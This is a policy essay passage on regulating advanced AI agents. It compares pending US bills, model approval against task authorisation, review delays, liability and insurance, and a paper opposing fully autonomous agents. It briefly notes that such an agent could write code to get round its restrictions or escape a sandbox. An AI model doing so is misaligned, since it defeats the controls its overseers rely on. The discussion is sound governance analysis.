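*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on advanced AI that were before the US Congress in early December 2026, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to licensing, because a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would face the same problem as certificate renewal, because someone must decide which changes to a model count as "substantial". It would give an official 180 days to define the term, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section*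 (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

Approving a model is different from authorising it to do a particular job. A model approved under the MONITOR Act could be used to pay capped refunds or to run a whole shop. Approving the model makes most sense for dangers that are present wherever it is used, such as an ability to help someone build a weapon. It does little to address a missing refund cap. In insulin delivery, the equivalent would be clearing a sensor, which a closed loop needs, but the clearance doesn't authorise anyone to connect the sensor to a pump and start dosing.

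Opponents worry about how governments would use the power. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects approval to lead to political favouritism, legal uncertainty and regulators who serve the industry. Its main example is from 2026, when the US government used export controls against Anthropic, and the company's most advanced models were unavailable for weeks. Businesses around the world that relied on them had little warning. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 in the same period at the government's request, and released it more widely only after official clearance.

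This is better evidence against improvised approval than against approval in general. Cato dislikes the FDA's process but concedes that it has to rest on technical grounds and offers companies due process. Tandem knew what evidence it had to produce, while Anthropic had no public standard to meet.

### What waiting costs

A careful process can also do harm by being slow. Control-IQ gave people in its main trial about 2.6 extra hours a day in the target glucose range. During the FDA's 151-day review, someone who would have gained as much therefore missed:

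2.6 hours × 151 days ≈ 390 hours in the target range

On the other side, if Tandem had skipped the trial, its customers would have discovered the two software faults at home.

If a developer replaces its AI model every three months, a review of that length would also end after the model's successor had gone on sale. Rules can in turn arrive late, as most of the SAFE AI Act, the strictest of the three bills, would take effect only after 18 months.

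Delaying the refund agent does little harm. If each claim takes an employee six minutes, 60 claims a day take six hours, and a 20-day trial postpones a saving of at most 120 hours of work. Customers still get their money in the meantime. Delay does far more harm to people with no good alternative, such as someone who has to manage their own insulin all night. A regulator could reasonably accept less evidence in such cases for the same risk, provided it had measured how badly people were doing without the software.

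### Agents that nobody should build

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) opposes building any agent that can write and run its own code beyond limits that people have set. The paper reviews research and products and concludes that risks to safety, privacy and security grow as people give up control. An agent that can create new code might create a way round its restrictions. The paper also describes a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

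An agent can act without approval and still not be fully autonomous in this sense. An insulin controller gives every dose by itself but can't rewrite its own software, so it would be acceptable, as would the refund agent. The shop's coding agent is a harder case because it writes and runs tests. Mitchell and colleagues put any agent that creates and runs code in their highest category, but their definition also requires the agent to go beyond preset constraints. A coding agent might therefore be acceptable in a sandbox it can't escape.

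Their review gives good reasons to expect risk to rise with autonomy, but it doesn't measure how fast. Feng and colleagues allow for exceptions, such as an agent confined to a closed simulation, or a task so complex that people would only add mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues accept that more autonomy can make agents more useful, but they find no clear benefit in the final step to full autonomy. The two groups disagree partly about whether a person who keeps some control can use it well, which is doubtful when an agent acts many times a minute.

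### Judgement, liability and insurance

Another view is that fixed limits don't suit a general system, because nobody can write a rule for every situation. In its published constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic generally favours good judgement over strict rules, while keeping a few absolute prohibitions. Society already trusts people this way. A medical licence, for example, lets a doctor treat problems that never came up in an exam.

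Outside pressures reinforce a doctor's judgement, though. The paper on continuing authorisation points out that employees hold back from harmful actions partly because of supervision, professional duties and the fear of being fired or sued. Agents don't respond to those pressures in the same way. Copies of one model can also make the same mistake in thousands of shops at once, while doctors' mistakes are more varied. If researchers could measure an agent's judgement well enough to predict what it would do in unfamiliar situations, the shop owner could leave many of the rows blank, but current safety benchmarks are far from allowing such predictions.

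Liability, by contrast, doesn't require anyone to list the dangers in advance. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would give the companies that know most about a model a reason to look for its faults. Carpenter and Ezell note that many industries have both liability and approval, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would combine a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block releases.

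But liability compensates victims only after the harm, and only if they can identify the company whose agent was responsible and that company has the money. If the model's developer had to pay for every wrong price, the shop's owner would also have less reason to take precautions such as limiting price changes.

Insurance would help with a company that can't pay. An insurer could easily work out a premium for the refund agent. If it expected one $6,000 loss every 20 years, the average cost would be $300 a year. For the agent that runs the shop, the insurer would have neither a maximum loss nor a record of past claims. It would probably set fixed limits of its own by capping its payouts, excluding some kinds of harm, and requiring a person to approve large orders and price changes.
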